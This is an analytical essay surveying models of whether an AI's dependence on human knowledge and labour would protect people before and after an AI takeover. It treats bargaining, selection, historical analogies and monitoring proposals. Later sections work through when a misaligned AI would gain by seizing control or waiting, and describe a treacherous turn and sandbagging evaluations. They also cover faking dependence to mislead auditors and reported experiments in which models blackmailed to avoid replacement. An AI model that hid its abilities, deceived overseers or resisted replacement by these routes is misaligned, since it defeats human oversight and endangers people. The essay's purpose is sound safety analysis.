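People might also get better terms if they could hurt the AI. If they could destroy a fraction γ of its potential output, it would accept giving them any share below 1 − θ + γ that kept them productive. At an independence of 0.95, the ability to destroy a tenth of its output would raise the most it would give them from 5% to 15%. But sabotage that destroys a tenth of a small AI economy's output would destroy only a ten-thousandth of the output of an economy a thousand times larger. And an AI that gives people a share only so that they won't damage it would be better off if they did not exist,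 so the threat of damage is a poor basis for a lasting relationship.

### Reading the model as one about knowledge

Mohseni's model covers everything people supply, without singling out their knowledge. θ can be interpreted as the fraction of productivity an AI would keep without human knowledge, but several parts of the model fit knowledge only loosely.

In the model, the AI's productivity drops as soon as people get less than the productive share, but in practice the drop could come much later. If an AI closed every university tomorrow, it might notice nothing for ten years and be short of chip engineers in thirty. An AI that looked only a few years ahead would give people less than it needed to.

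Knowledge is also easier to use up as a bargaining chip than labour. An engineer can reveal only once which impurity ruins a batch, whereas a line worker can sell another day's work tomorrow. If the engineer trains an apprentice, she creates a second supplier, and the two can undercut each other. Yet in Henrich's model of small populations, a hard skill needs many learners to survive. Training many people therefore helps keep a trade alive but weakens each member's bargaining position, unless they act together as a medieval guild did.

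Nobody knows who will make the next decade's discoveries, so an AI that needs new ideas couldn't just pay the cheapest supplier. It would have to support a great many people, most of whom would find nothing. This raises the productive share and is probably the best news for humanity in this line of reasoning.

If a few towns of specialists were enough, though, the productive share would be tiny, say a thousandth of all resources. If all of humanity got only that much, its payoff would be about 0.01, so an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would instead have to match people's fallback of 0.32. Most people's welfare would then depend on what they could keep without a deal, and that might be very little after a takeover.

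### Taxation instead of theft

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) presents a scenario in which a superintelligent AI cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections from the scenario one at a time.

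At first, governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity. It would rather steal than pay, but it would rather pay than be punished for stealing. So it pays if the threat is believable. The threat is believable only if punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it, and a society might reasonably let small thefts go.

Next, suppose no government can punish the AI, but there are equally strong rivals nearby and people can move. People can then restrain the local AI without being able to fight it, because if it takes everything, they leave and it gets much less in later years. Suppose stealing brings it 10 this year and 2 every year afterwards, while skimming a little brings in 6 every year. By stealing, it gains 4 now but loses 4 in every later year. According to Thompson's formula, it will skim if it values next year at least half as much as this year.

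Even if the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere else to go, it still has reason to leave them some of what they produce. People who have lost everything have no incentive to produce much more, so a patient AI would tax them but leave enough to make work worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson similarly argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in the prosperity of everyone he taxes. Thompson extends Olson's idea to slavery, arguing that a patient slave-owning AI would provide healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it.

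In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc than that, it has to pay in advance. Suppose zinc delivered later is worth 8 to the AI, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 6. The AI pays if it values the later period at least three-quarters as much as the present. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence. Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, but if the AI pays, people get the same payoff as when governments could protect them.

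This last argument applies better to discoveries than to zinc, because an AI could seize a warehouse of metal but not a theorem that no one has thought of yet. In Thompson's account, people always deliver after they are paid, since the AI would otherwise take back what it could. But an AI that couldn't tell an idle researcher from an unlucky one might be unwilling to pay in advance.

Thompson also warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safer might backfire, since a short-sighted AI has less reason to limit what it takes from people. But patience protects people only while the AI gains more by taxing them than by using their resources some other way. Suppose taxing people brings in 6 every year, while replacing them with robots would bring in nothing for the first year and 7 every year after that. An AI that valued next year's income at half of this year's would keep taxing people,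 while one that valued it at more than about 86% would start replacing them.

The paper doesn't discuss that option until its conclusion, where it considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, perhaps by polluting. Thompson suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it isn't clear what they would bribe it with.

Mohseni and Thompson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Thompson's account, an AI that skims or taxes takes part of what people make and gives them nothing in return. Thompson rightly counts this as avoiding catastrophe. But by Mohseni's standard, the relationship may already have failed, because people could well be worse off than if AI had never existed.

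### Help that reaches the right AIs

An AI that depends on people might come to treat them well without calculating that it should. Versions of AI systems compete for computers and customers, and those that help people might spread because people help them in return. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection and find that dependence alone doesn't produce the kindness Butler expected.

A thriving human society benefits every AI, even those that do nothing to support it. Suppose one family of AI systems spends a tenth of its income on public health, and the healthier population repairs everyone's data centres. Its selfish competitors get the same repairs without spending anything on public health, so they grow faster.

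Helpfulness can spread only if people direct their support to the AIs that helped. In Lo and Zhao's model, this matters most after a disaster. Copies of one AI share the same software and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them at once. Helpfulness is some disadvantage in normal years, but if people restore the helpful copies first, it saves the family of copies from being wiped out in a disaster.

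Let *p* be the chance of such a disaster in each generation of AIs, and *c* the fraction of its income that a helpful copy gives up. Let *a* be the chance that people restore a helpful copy, with 1 − *a* the chance that they restore a selfish one by mistake. Finally, let *h* be the AIs' own ability to recover, as a fraction of what people can do for them. Selection then favours a family in which the fraction of helpful copies is

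*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. With a 2% chance of disaster, a cost of 10%, perfect accuracy and no ability to recover alone, the fraction is 0.2. So even AIs that depend on people completely would spend only a fifth of their effort on helping. If people are right 95% of the time, the fraction falls to about 0.15. If they are right less than about 86% of the time, it falls to zero.

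The helpful fraction also reaches zero once the AIs can do about a fifth as much for themselves as people can do for them, however accurate people are. This can happen even if the AIs get no better at repairs. If human repair capacity is fixed and the number of AIs doubles, each AI gets half as much help, which doubles *h*. Starting from *h* = 0.1 with perfect accuracy, one doubling cuts the helpful fraction from about 10% to less than 1%.

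Support in ordinary times can have a larger effect than rescue after disasters. A hospital might share its records only with developers whose systems had served its patients well. If such rewards add 20% to a helpful copy's income, and people give them to the right copies 80% of the time, helpful copies gain 12% over selfish ones and give up 10% by helping. Selection then favours complete helpfulness. This is perhaps the most practical result in the paper, because people who hold knowledge that AI developers want can already choose whom to share it with.

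But checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort. A hospital that doesn't check still benefits from AIs that other hospitals have made more helpful. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check can die out for the same reason that helpful AIs can, unless they get some extra benefit.

The model does support one strong version of the argument from dependence. If AIs cannot recover from disasters at all without people, and human help shrinks with the human population, AIs cannot drive human numbers to zero. As people become fewer, repairs get worse and disasters cut the AI population back until people recover. But the people alive in the meantime are still at risk. In the simulation of this case, human and AI numbers crash in turn and then recover, because selection keeps the helpful fraction at 20%, while people need 32% to keep growing alongside many AIs.

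Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They also count hardware and money as human help, not just know-how. But the general point doesn't depend on the numbers. AIs as a group might need people badly even if no individual AI gained anything by looking after them.

### States that need their citizens

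The history of governments is a rough test of what people gain from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern states serve their citizens partly because the states need them to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive institutions to this reliance. States had reason to build schools if they wanted a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army.

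The schools are the closest parallel to informational dependence, because the state needed the knowledge people would gain there. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that became democracies after about two generations, partly because they had invested in education and the rule of law. This supports the view that rulers who need educated subjects eventually have to give them a say. It also means that both governments had educated workers for decades before they allowed free elections. An AI that expected to need people for only twenty years might never concede anything.

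Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics. There are exceptions such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. But rentier states fit Mohseni's result about suppliers fairly well, because the ruler rewards the few people he can't replace and has much less reason to please the rest.

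States differ from AI in ways that mostly make the comparison too optimistic. Their rulers are human and usually have relatives and friends among the governed. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. An AI that needed people only for their knowledge could use machines as guards. Much of citizens' influence over governments has come from what they could physically do and the taxes they paid, and people would have neither source of influence over such an AI.

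### Horses after the tractor

Horses are a harsher test, since people once depended on them for farming and transport. Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* counts over 25 million American horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, after machines had taken over most of their work. If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* dates the peak to around 1910 and describes a similar collapse of more than 80%. It adds that the surviving horses were either still useful or belonged to people who loved them.

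While farmers needed horses, they fed and sheltered them well enough to work, much as an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people enough to keep them productive. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, the cropland that fed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and draft animals on farms, in cities and in mines ate the output of roughly 27% of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. Farmers who replaced their horses with tractors could grow other crops on that land.

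The comparison exaggerates the danger in some ways. Unlike people, horses could not strike, own land or foresee that tractors would replace them. A population can also fall over forty years without mass killing if nobody breeds replacements. And horse numbers have recovered somewhat, although hardly any farm or city needs horses for work. Cowboy Way gives a recent figure of about 10.3 million, not counting mules. People keep those horses mostly because they like them, and an AI that cared nothing for people would have no such reason to keep us.

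Some very unequal partnerships last. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived for well over a billion years. But most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. Mohseni points to a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion altogether after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had been doing.

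### An AI with no need to trade

An AI that stopped needing people might also stop having any reason to harm them. Barnett raises this objection in the discussion beneath *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which mainly proposes legal rights for AIs. Barnett argues that as AIs come to dominate the economy, people will be easier to harm, but harming them will achieve less. Most of us have no reason to attack hunter-gatherers because they never interfere with our goals, but we might have one if they ran the world's major governments.

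Barnett expects the objection that people might end up more like wild animals, which lose their forests to roads and farms even though nobody has anything against them. Barnett thinks people would do better than animals because they can negotiate and organise, and might enhance their own minds to keep up. AIs might also adopt a rule against harming less capable minds, since any of them could one day be less capable than others.

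Byrnes disagrees in the same discussion. He argues that human norms hold because nearly everybody wants to be the kind of person others respect, and he doesn't expect AIs to share that motive. He also argues that people would have less to offer in negotiations every year. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting, and by the logic of bargaining both sides would gain from the deal.

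Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's objection. If the AI can get all it wants without taking anything people have, failed talks end the exchange but leave people as well off as they were before AI (δ is zero in the model). People suffer only if the AI wants something they are using, and it need not attack them to get it. It could outbid them for land and electricity. American farmers likewise had no hostility toward horses when they put pasture to other uses.

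So the disagreement is largely about the AI's goals. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone indefinitely, and satisfying them would take few resources if they wanted only food and comfort. Mohseni adds that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with modest goals has reason to resist being changed. An AI with open-ended goals could use any resource it got. Greenblatt estimates that an AI would give up only a trivial amount by sparing people, but an AI that puts no value at all on people gains nothing by sparing them.

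Property law could protect people's land for a while after their labour and knowledge were no longer worth paying for, but only as long as somebody enforced it. If the courts and police were AIs, people would keep their land only if those AIs cared about them or had been built so that they could not break the law.

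## How dependence affects the timing of a takeover

An AI might be able to control the courts, the police and the army years before it could make a chip without human help. If it seized power during those years, it would still need the people it ruled. Whether that need would protect anyone depends on how long it lasted and whether the AI would wait until it no longer needed people before seizing power.

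### Control and self-sufficiency

If AI systems could take lasting control of the world before they could survive and multiply without people, an AI that killed everyone during that period would also destroy itself, as Cotra points out. An AI that understands this has a strong reason to keep enough people alive until it no longer needs them. It has no such reason to delay taking control, just as someone can buy a company without first learning every employee's job.

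Dependence can even give an AI a reason to take control. An AI that needs free people is vulnerable to them, because workers can strike, governments can cut off electricity, and a developer can shut a model down. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI bent on preserving itself might rationally try to stop depending on people entirely and then ensure they could never disable it. If robotics were not advanced enough for that, the AI could still gain power by secretly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people or companies to do tasks, or hacking critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues expect any deal between people and such an AI to last only until the AI can take over.

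The most alarming recent forecasts concern the control date. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, which is that AI systems pursuing goals are in control, and even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

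That definition doesn't require AIs to run mines or repair power stations without help. The forecasts for self-sufficiency are later. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not reach it by 2036, and Lee's median is about fifty years away. If AIs took over at the end of 2029, they would depend on the people they ruled for about six years on Cotra's forecast and for more than forty on Lee's.

Subtracting one person's forecast from another's is crude, though. Anyone who expects a takeover within three years probably also expects useful robots sooner than Lee does. A takeover would also affect when AIs become self-sufficient. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would expect AIs to try to automate physical work whether or not they had already taken over, and an AI in charge could direct whole industries to build robots. A violent takeover that cut trade and scattered engineers might instead delay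 self-sufficiency by years.

The interval could also be very short, or there could be none. If Byrnes is right that a capable AI could run on salvaged chips and solar panels, the two dates would nearly coincide. And if people kept control while automating the whole chip industry, an AI that later escaped their control could do without them from the first day.

To hold power during the interval, an AI would have to keep people working, whether or not they were working for it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could make it unclear whether the trouble came from AI, the government or a technology company. Engineers who couldn't tell who was in charge would probably keep going to work.

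Even a long interval would not make everyone safe. Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers could still let billions of other people die.

### Waiting and acting early

An AI that depends on people has a reason to delay any takeover that would disrupt what they supply. If it acted too soon, it might lose know-how it cannot replace, or discover too late that it cannot do work it has never tried. Waiting may also make it more powerful, as people hand it more responsibility. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting strategy, called a treacherous turn, in which an AI pretends to share people's goals until it is strong enough to pursue its own.

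An AI that waits to take over gives people time to correct, catch or replace it. Retraining could remove the goals it wanted power for, and investigators could find evidence of its plan. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI that knows a new version will replace it may be under pressure to act without being sure that its plan will work.

Mutual suspicion can lead an AI to attempt a takeover sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain an advantage over them, while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Preparing an emergency shutdown would make people safer from an AI that was not ready to act, but an AI that was nearly ready could respond by acting immediately.

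Replacement is a particular problem for the argument from dependence, because the AI that waits may not be the one that benefits. An AI that spared the chip engineers for ten years would gain nothing if a successor with different goals then inherited the factories. Developers now release new leading models several times a year, but dependence might last for decades.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of replacement can affect what models do. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises experiments that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They gave models a fictional company's emails, where a model could learn that an AI with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. In many cases the model acted to protect its original goal, sometimes by blackmail. In one deliberately extreme scenario, the models often failed to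 report that an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen.

The experiments used invented situations and older models, and no model had to consider whether it could survive without people, so we can't infer from them how much weight an AI would give to its dependence on people. They show that a model sometimes acts against its operators when it expects to lose its position.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could use this tendency as a test, by faking an AI's replacement in a sealed environment and seeing whether the AI tried to escape. They warn that such experiments would need extreme care. The test would fail if the AI recognised it, and Christiano says models can already become aware that someone is testing them.

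### When waiting pays

Some invented numbers show how these reasons trade off. Suppose an AI that acts now has a 50% chance of taking control, but would lose 60% of what it hopes to gain, because the upheaval would destroy knowledge and work that it still needs from people. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits five years, it will be self-sufficient, so it will lose nothing, and its chance of success will have risen to 80%. But in each of those years, people have a chance *s* of stopping it for good. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *s*)<sup>5</sup>, which is more than 0.2 if *s* is below about 24%.

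If the AI could keep a controlled workforce that cut its loss to 20%, acting now would be worth 0.4, and waiting would be better only if *s* were below about 13%. The table gives this threshold for other losses and lengths of dependence, with the chances of success unchanged.

| Loss from acting now | 2 years to self-sufficiency | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 24% | 13% | 2.7% |
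| 20% | 29% | 13% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| None | 21% | 9% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Even an AI that would lose nothing by acting now might wait five years, because its chance of success is rising. It would do so if its yearly chance of being stopped were below 9%. Dependence raises this threshold to 24%, so it changes the decision only when the yearly chance lies between those figures. A quiet takeover that left nearly everybody at work might lose the AI only 5% of the takeover's value, which gives a threshold of about 10%. An AI that could manage this would have little reason to delay because of its dependence, but good reason to avoid violence.

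The thresholds also fall as dependence lasts longer. If the AI needed people for another fifty years, a yearly risk of 3% would be enough to make it act now, even at a loss of 60%. Slow progress in robotics would therefore keep people useful for longer but make an early takeover more tempting.

An AI that expects to be replaced might still wait if it thinks its successors will share its goals. Suppose its developer replaces it every year, nothing else threatens it, and each new version has an 80% chance of keeping the same goals. Then *s* is effectively 20%, and the AI waits if dependence lasts five years and the loss is 60%. If the chance of keeping the same goals is 70%, *s* is 30% and the AI acts. Developers who were better at changing an AI's goals would therefore give it more reason to act early.

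*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar choice. An AI earns a steady reward but risks shutdown in every period. It can give up some reward to confront its overseers, which always succeeds and ends the risk. Suppose it earns one unit a year and values each year's reward at 95% of the previous year's. At a 10% yearly risk of shutdown, it can expect about 7 units without a confrontation, compared with 20 if it were safe, so it should confront its overseers if it would give up less than about 13 units by doing so. At a 2% risk, the limit is about 5.5. If the AI would lose 8 units by losing human know-how, that loss would restrain it at the 2% risk but not at the 10% risk.

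That model leaves out the possibility that a takeover fails, which strongly affects when the AI would act. If the chance of success now were 5% instead of 50%, acting now would be worth only 0.02 in the five-year example, and the AI would wait unless its yearly risk of being stopped exceeded about 52%.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes an AI that has taken control but still has a use for people. In the version where the AI's developer refuses to slow down, a misaligned model called Agent-4 secretly designs its replacement, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-4 therefore has much less reason to act before it is replaced.

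In the scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by the end of 2027. It decides not to because people could probably still "pull the plug", and instead gains influence by giving officials excellent advice and trading favours. The scenario describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

In 2028 people still work, building new factories under Agent-5's direction. It instructs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining every detail because its designs are generations ahead of human ones. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. By late 2029 people are obsolete outside a few niche industries, and most of them live in luxury on a basic income.

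In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI waits unusually long before it turns on humans. It has already captured the governments and monitoring systems that might have stopped it, so waiting carries hardly any risk and makes success more certain. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then hunts down the survivors with drones. In AI 2027's short summary, the AI releases the weapon after it has built enough robots.

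In the full version, the AI also kills people because they occupy land it wants for factories and solar panels. Their usefulness protects them while it lasts, but losing it does not by itself give the AI a motive to kill them. Their knowledge is not the main thing keeping them alive, since by 2028 they are supplying labour to an AI that knows far more than they do. The AI does keep some information about people by scanning the victims' brains and storing the copies for possible study or revival.

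This is a story, and it compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The date of the killing depends heavily on how fast the robots multiply. If robots broke down as often as Lee expects, an AI could follow the same strategy and keep people working for decades.

### Promises and hidden abilities

People could try to use the interval to bargain for their safety afterwards. Mohseni uses a two-stage version of the bargaining model to explain why this is difficult. In the first stage, people and the AI reach a deal, which people can preserve by halting further development. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again when the AI is more capable and more independent.

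In the earlier example, AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5 today. With equal bargaining power, people get 18% of the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.84, and the AI produces 0.82. If development continues, the AI will become ten times as capable and its independence will rise to 0.92. A deal giving people 20% at that point would be better for both sides than stopping now, because people's payoff would be 0.86 and the AI would produce 8. But by then the AI could produce 9.2 alone, so it would have no reason to keep to the deal. A new bargain would give people a payoff of about 0.44. If people foresee this, they halt development, and neither side gets the gains from the later deal.

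The AI could avoid the halt by committing to the 20% in advance. Mohseni shows that if it can commit to a future share, people will halt development only when no deal could have left both sides better off. But it is hard to find a commitment that would still bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it. People would also have to negotiate the terms, and they would get better ones early, while the AI still needed them. During that time, the AI would have some incentive to keep its word, since breaking it could lose people's help. That incentive would disappear once the AI no longer needed them, which is when they would most need it to keep its promise.

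People also have to know when to halt development. Another of Mohseni's results assumes that they would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it, and that such AIs are not too common. Every highly capable AI then hides its ability if it loses less than (1 − η)*V* by doing so, where *V* is what the AI gains if development continues and η is the chance that an evaluation exposes an AI that is hiding its ability. If *V* is 100 and evaluations expose 30% of the AIs that hide, an AI will accept any loss below 70 to hide its ability.

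A well-meaning AI could also have reason to underperform on evaluations, for example if it wanted to cure diseases and expected people to shut it down once they saw how capable it was. So catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was misaligned, and an AI with a low score could be more capable than the score suggests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

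### Measuring the need for people

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. Cotra has proposed counting the people whose work supports AI, which would measure much of this dependence. In Asterisk, she suggests finding out how automated TSMC and power generation already are, and researchers could repeat the survey as automation spreads.

On 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposed wider monitoring, from the software to the machines that make chip-making machines. It would combine data on each industry's adoption of AI with experiments on how much AI speeds up the work. She would also like developers to report what share of their code changes AI both writes and reviews, because this indicates how much authority people have handed over. She thinks standard benchmarks would not be enough to raise an alarm, since models keep reaching the top scores without being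 able to take over the world.

Such reporting would cost little compared with a chip factory, but companies might resist it because news of rapid progress would attract imitators and news of slow progress might drive away investors. An independent body could publish totals for the whole industry, although there are so few leading developers that outsiders might guess each one's contribution. Firms might be more willing to report to a government agency in confidence. Cotra doubts that a small agency could interpret the evidence quickly enough, or that people would believe its warning without seeing the evidence themselves.

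It would be hardest to judge how much an AI still depends on people when that dependence is nearly over. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. She also suggests watching for attempts by an AI to become more self-sufficient, since an AI trying to take over soon would need to make them.

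A rule that halts an AI once it no longer needs people would have the same weakness as a rule based on capability, because an AI that expected to be halted would try to appear to need them. It could not easily hide mines, factories or millions of robots, but it could hide knowledge much more easily. An AI that had mastered a technician's trade could keep asking for advice and make an occasional mistake. If auditors sent the technician home for a month as a test, the AI could let the technician's machine jam. A count of the people the AI needs for physical work would therefore be more trustworthy than a count of the people it needs for their knowledge.

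### Keeping people necessary

Governments could try to prolong the dependence as well as measure it. They might require that human crews maintain power stations, or reserve certain steps in chipmaking for people. Mohseni's slightly different suggestion is to preserve people's ability to make things worse for AI if bargaining fails. A crew that can cut off a data centre's electricity has this ability even if robots could do all the crew's ordinary work, as long as the AI can't stop the crew from reaching the switch.

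A rule that keeps people in jobs machines could do might cost more in lost output than in wages. For example, a chip factory that earns $10 billion a year might be able to replace 2,000 technicians who cost $100,000 each. Keeping them would cost $200 million a year. If relying on people also reduced output by 5%, the factory would lose another $500 million, and similar slowdowns would occur wherever the rule applied. Slower chip production could also slow medical research, and some people would have to keep doing dull or dangerous work that machines could have done.

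Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. A country that kept people in its factories could fall behind one that did not, so the rule would probably need an international agreement and inspectors to enforce it. In AI 2027, American commanders are uncomfortable about removing people from military decisions, but they agree once the AI convinces them that China is building terrifying weapons. Cotra describes a similar dilemma in supervising AI research. People can check everything, which slows the work, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take over.

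To keep AI dependent on human knowledge, the rule would have to stop AI from learning work as well as from doing it. Preserving the need for a technician's knowledge would mean banning cameras from her repairs, keeping her notes away from models, and perhaps giving up AI help that would prevent accidents. People could also lose her skill if nobody had recorded it.

The leverage would also belong only to the people who did the reserved work or had the reserved knowledge, like the small elite in Mohseni's calculation. A few hundred licensed engineers could bargain for their own safety, or an AI could bribe them.

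Prolonging dependence would also lengthen the AI's wait. In the table, extending the wait from five years to ten lowers the threshold from 24% to 13%, so an AI facing a 20% yearly risk of being stopped would switch from waiting to acting. People would gain some protection against extinction but run a greater risk of an early takeover. Better security could offset that risk by making an early attempt less likely to succeed.

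The delay helps most if people are good at catching misaligned systems. Suppose security has cut the chance that an early takeover succeeds to 5%, so the AI prefers to wait five years even at a 40% yearly risk of being stopped. People then have a 92% chance of stopping it before it becomes self-sufficient. If the yearly risk is only 2%, their chance over the five years falls to less than 10%.
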